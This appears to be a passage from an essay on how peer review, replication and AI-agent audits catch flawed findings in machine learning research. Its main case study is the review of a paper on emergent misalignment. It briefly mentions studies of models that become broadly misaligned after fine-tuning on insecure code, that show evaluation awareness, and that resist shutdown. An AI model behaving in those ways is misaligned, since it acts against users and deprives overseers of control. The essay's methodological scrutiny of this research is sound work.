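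This ranking would have put composite numbers and prompt layout near the top. It might well have missed the mixing matrix in the toy network, because the original team had considered the residual connection and plausibly thought it harmless. Only retraining without the matrix would have revealed the mistake, so it is worth saving a few runs for components that nobody suspects.

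## What peer review and replication caught and missed

Referees can ask for missing ablations before a paper appears, and a published review shows which ones they requested. *Nature* released a *Peer Review File* for the emergent misalignment paper by Betley and colleagues, containing two rounds of reports and replies. The first referee recommended acceptance. The second asked for most of the extra experiments and still had "substantial reservations" at the end. A third reviewed jointly with one of the others.

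### What the referees asked for

The second referee suspected that the insecure code contained words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload", and asked for a control that used the same words in harmless code. Betley and colleagues declined to run it. They had filtered the data, and in 6,000 examples "kill" and "exploit" never appeared, while "payload" appeared five times as part of ordinary function calls. They added that if the vocabulary mattered, the model trained on the same code with educational requests should also have become misaligned. The word counts answer the objection well, but the second argument is weaker, because an educational request could suppress an effect of vocabulary along with any other effect of the code.

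The referee also wanted the "evil numbers" experiment moved to the appendix unless it had controls. Betley and colleagues trained models on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with no system prompt, and on numbers it had produced with a similar but harmless system prompt. Neither control led to emergent misalignment. They also tested GPT-4o at lower temperatures, which make its answers less random, and found misalignment at each of them.

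When asked to check the GPT-4o judge against human ratings, Betley and colleagues replied that the judge could tell a model instructed to be evil from one instructed to be helpful, and that their own reading broadly agreed with its scores, but they gave no rate of agreement. They argued that the exact size of the effect mattered little because the paper's point was that the effect exists. That argument is fair for the paper's main point but less so for comparisons between models, since Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of judge and cutoff could more than triple a misalignment rate.

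Betley and colleagues had tested a base model, one without chat training, by having it fill in a code template for a website. The referee came closest to the problem of format when calling this test "very in-distribution", meaning too similar to the training data to show broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues kept the test because many of the harmful completions had nothing to do with security flaws. Later work supported both views, finding that insecure-code models do give broadly harmful answers, and give more of them when the prompt resembles code.

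The referee made another request that looks better in hindsight, noting that real training sets would probably contain only a small share of unsafe examples and that the paper had not tested such mixtures. Betley and colleagues had earlier cited work by Wang and colleagues, in which misalignment appeared only when 75 percent of the examples were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that 20 percent was enough, provided the system prompt asked for a Python string. Testing mixtures during review might have revealed this, but only if someone had also changed the format of the test.

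### The question nobody asked

The referee repeatedly asked whether the effect extended beyond code and what happened inside the models. In response, Betley and colleagues cited follow-up studies of bad medical, financial and sports advice, and work that found a misalignment direction in activation space. The editor agreed that they could cite the results from other domains instead of repeating those experiments. Betley and colleagues described all the datasets as "innocuous user requests paired with harmful assistant responses".

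No referee asked whether that shared format could make the resulting models look more alike than they were, although the second reply lists sensitivity to formatting among the questions that the rewritten paper tests. The shared direction was another team's claim, so the referees had less reason to examine it. In this way, a confounded result can support a reviewed paper without anyone having reviewed the result.

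Much of the second round dealt with other matters, such as whether "emergent" was the right word and whether earlier work on refusals had made the finding unsurprising.

### Who corrected the findings

| Claim | Claimed | Corrected | Who corrected it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation makes classifiers robust | 2015 | 2016 | A doctoral student and his supervisor | Enough detail to train distilled networks |
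| Othello-GPT's board is non-linear | 2022 | 2023 | A new team with one of the original researchers | The trained network |
| GPT-4 got worse at identifying primes | July 2023 | July 2023 | Two outside academics | The published test and access to the models |
| A toy network computes in superposition | 2025 | 2026 | A new team with one of the original researchers | A network small enough to retrain |
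| Probes detect evaluation awareness | 2025 | 2026 | One outside researcher | An open-weight model and public prompts |
| Emergent misalignment has one shared direction | 2025 | 2026 | Another team | Open-weight models and the datasets |
| Shutdown resistance shows self-preservation | 2025 | 2025 | A company whose model was tested | The test's design and access to the models |
| Claude can detect injected thoughts | 2025 | From 2025, in part | An outside researcher, then several teams | Open-weight models as substitutes for Claude |

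The shutdown row describes a common reading of Palisade's results, which Palisade did not favour. The table omits the BERT neuron illusion because Bolukbasi and colleagues caught it in their own experiment.

None of these corrections came from peer review. Reviewers at leading conferences accepted both the distillation paper and the first Othello paper. Critics responded to the GPT-4 study while it was still a preprint, before reviewers had a chance to find the problem.

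The critics mostly needed a model they could run and a clear account of what the original team had done. Released code helped, but Carlini and Wagner did without it by training distilled networks themselves. Access to the model matters more when a claim is about the model's internals. Nobody outside Anthropic can inject a concept into Claude's activations, which is one reason the dispute about introspection remains open.

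### An audit of interpretability papers

Referees would have an easier job if papers stated what their conclusions depend on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers stated their *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, suppose researchers replace the activations in one part of a network and the output changes. This shows that the part normally causes the behaviour only if the replacement did not switch on another, usually dormant pathway.

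The audit asked four questions about each paper:

- **Does the abstract make a causal claim?** Two did so explicitly and eight implicitly. None named the strategy that would justify the claim.
- **Does the main text state the assumptions?** None had a section for them. Six discussed them in part and four not at all.
- **Does the paper try to falsify any of them?** None did fully, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis.
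- **Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions?** This happened in five papers and partly in three more. Such a score might measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the network's output.

The two papers that kept validation and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that this small, hand-picked sample, coded by one person, is weak evidence of how common the problem is. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They call the absence of a dedicated section in all 30 their robust finding, but the coders could not tell from an abstract whether the paper had such a section. The coders also often disagreed. On whether papers disclosed assumptions, their agreement beyond chance was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The number of papers that relied on a validation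 score was 19 or 26, depending on how the disagreements were settled.

The proposal to list assumptions and test at least one is still sensible. It would probably help more with assumptions that someone already doubts than with those that seem harmless, like the toy network's residual connection.

### Checklists, preregistration and negative results

Large machine learning conferences ask researchers to fill in a reproducibility checklist, but Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, point out that hardly anyone verifies the answers. They had an AI system compare 100 randomly chosen papers from the NeurIPS conference with their code. The system couldn't retrieve code for 13 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in the other 87, mostly missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the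 code did. Only 8 percent of papers had code it could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 percent wrong and another 8.3 percent trivial. Checklists have not ensured complete code, but the audit had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they help.

Betley and colleagues preregistered 48 questions, fixing them before seeing the results, in addition to the eight they had selected. Misalignment still appeared on the new questions, but less often, and the second referee noted rates of about 3 percent or less for every model except GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, added later, had much higher rates. This is fairly good evidence that preregistration is useful, because it confirmed that the effect was not limited to the original eight questions and suggested that those eight had made it look larger.

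In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents propose ways to make models safer. Before training, each agent writes a short paper without results, which the system then freezes. A second AI rejects the method if the code differs materially from the paper, so an agent cannot invent a new rationale after seeing its score. An agent can still try many methods, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that picking the best of about 150 inflates the winning score. They use a separate benchmark and behavioural tests to check the gains.

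Preregistration does nothing about a bad choice that seems natural beforehand, such as Othello's black and white labels.

Researchers also need somewhere to publish corrections. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argued for a dedicated venue and listed prominent papers that other researchers had publicly contested, including one that won an award at ICML 2022. NeurIPS now has something similar. According to its *MLRC 2026*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has become an official track and welcomes failed replications as well as successful ones. It is too early to tell how many errors it will catch. Negative results need review too, since they can also depend on an incidental choice, as the failed replication of introspection on Llama 3.1 405B probably did.

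### AI agents that rerun papers

Rerunning experiments was long too laborious to do routinely, but AI agents are making it easier. For a challenge held around ICML 2026, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 of the conference's papers in 19 days. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that at least one claim held up in 51 percent of the papers, while 23 percent had at least one claim that an agent had falsified or contested. In one confirmed case, an evaluation was distorted by padding tokens, which are added to make inputs the same length and which researchers would not normally mention in a hypothesis. But some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

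When an AI agent fails to reproduce a result, the fault is often the agent's. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 papers. With the code, data and trained weights available, the best agent reproduced only 41 percent. Without code, the best rate was 15 percent. Failed attempts used on average 29 percent of their computing budget, so most agents stopped early. The study did not include the strongest available models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its replication agent, Faraday, failed on several results that the team is confident were sound.

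Results can also change from run to run. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, ran their system on four papers, an average of three times each. Across runs, the system divided the same paper into different claims to test, matched the original numbers to different degrees, and used different rules for accepting evidence. A replication may also succeed because the model remembers the published answer. Haklay and colleagues found signs of this in an agent that explains the parts of language models.

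In press reports of another audit, the headline rate depends on which papers are counted. The company SAI had agents check the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, and they could reproduce more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) reports this as eight of 105 completed replications, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports it as eight of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Many failures came from missing files, broken software or models that companies had since withdrawn, none of which makes a finding false. The median cost was about $8,900 per paper.

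A more basic limitation is that a faithful rerun repeats the incidental choice along with the finding, so an agent would have reported a successful replication for most of the cases in the table above.

### Checks that change something

Agents are more useful here when they vary the experiment. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by running the code, repeating the experiment and then testing whether the finding extends to new data or another model. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 of them by AI. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found and reported 51 more. In one project it got a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66 and traced the difference to the original calculation, which had used only a subset of the examples.

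The experts were three of the researchers themselves, and only one assessed each project, so the figures are less reliable than they look. The comparison with weaker versions of the agent is more persuasive. Agreement with the experts was above 80 percent for the full agent but averaged about 45 percent for versions that could not see the code or could not run it.

AI reviewers that only read papers have similar trouble. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes Wei and colleagues' study of 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models together failed to mention 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

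Error detection is improving quickly where researchers can specify the errors in advance. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best models' detection rate on a benchmark of flawed policy papers rose from about 30 to 99 percent in eighteen months. That benchmark uses a fixed catalogue of error types, and it is harder to catalogue a design choice that nobody suspects, such as a mixing matrix.

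Economics has perhaps the most promising example. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the published data and code of 4,452 articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices and carried out a sensitivity analysis, changing the settings of a calculation to see whether the result holds. The same procedure could test prompt layouts or output scales, but it needs complete code, which few of the NeurIPS papers had.

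### Referees or open criticism

One could argue that this expects too much of referees, who are unpaid and rarely have time to run experiments. Critics on the internet are also faster. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the GPT-4 study within days. The emergent misalignment paper first appeared in February 2025, and by the second round of review several other groups had published follow-ups, which Betley and colleagues cited to answer many of the referees' requests.

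The argument is right about speed, but referees can ask for an experiment without running it themselves. The second referee had not tried to run the released code in the first round, but still got two new controls for the numbers experiment by making them a condition for keeping it in the main text. A critic on a blog can't set that kind of condition. Some of the most useful requests, such as a few composite numbers for GPT-4, would also have taken little effort to meet.

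Open criticism also goes mainly to claims that many people have heard of. A referee has to read the obscure paper as well.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

The known cases in this field are the ones someone caught, so they cannot show how often incidental choices produce findings. Suppose researchers have published 1,000 findings and critics have overturned eight. If critics catch 80 percent of flawed findings, then 10 of the 1,000 were flawed, but if they catch 2 percent, then 400 were.

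Most corrections in the table came within about a year of the claim, but this is misleading because a 2025 claim that takes five years to correct cannot be there yet. The table also over-represents famous claims, cheap experiments and models that outsiders can run.

To estimate the error rate, researchers would have to sample findings without regard to whether they looked suspicious, then vary the incidental choices in each. None of the large audits does quite this. The one by Iversen and colleagues used a random sample but compared papers with code instead of varying the choices. 程 describes a checker that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2 percent of papers, but more than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas, and testing only prime numbers is not an objective error of that kind. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited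 findings on 20 newer models and found that 44 percent of them had largely disappeared. This measures how findings age, and a finding that no longer applies to the models of 2026 may still have been correct about those of 2023.

Two independent checks of the same work can give a rough estimate of what both missed. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the agent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, or 77 percent. If the 118 failures it reported were the same share of all failures, there were about 153 in total. The experts and the agent found 138 between them, which would leave about 15 that neither noticed. The true number is probably higher because both are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, although any false alarms among the 51 failures that only the agent reported would lower the estimate. Both also worked from the same checklist, so the estimate excludes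 any kind of failure the checklist left out.
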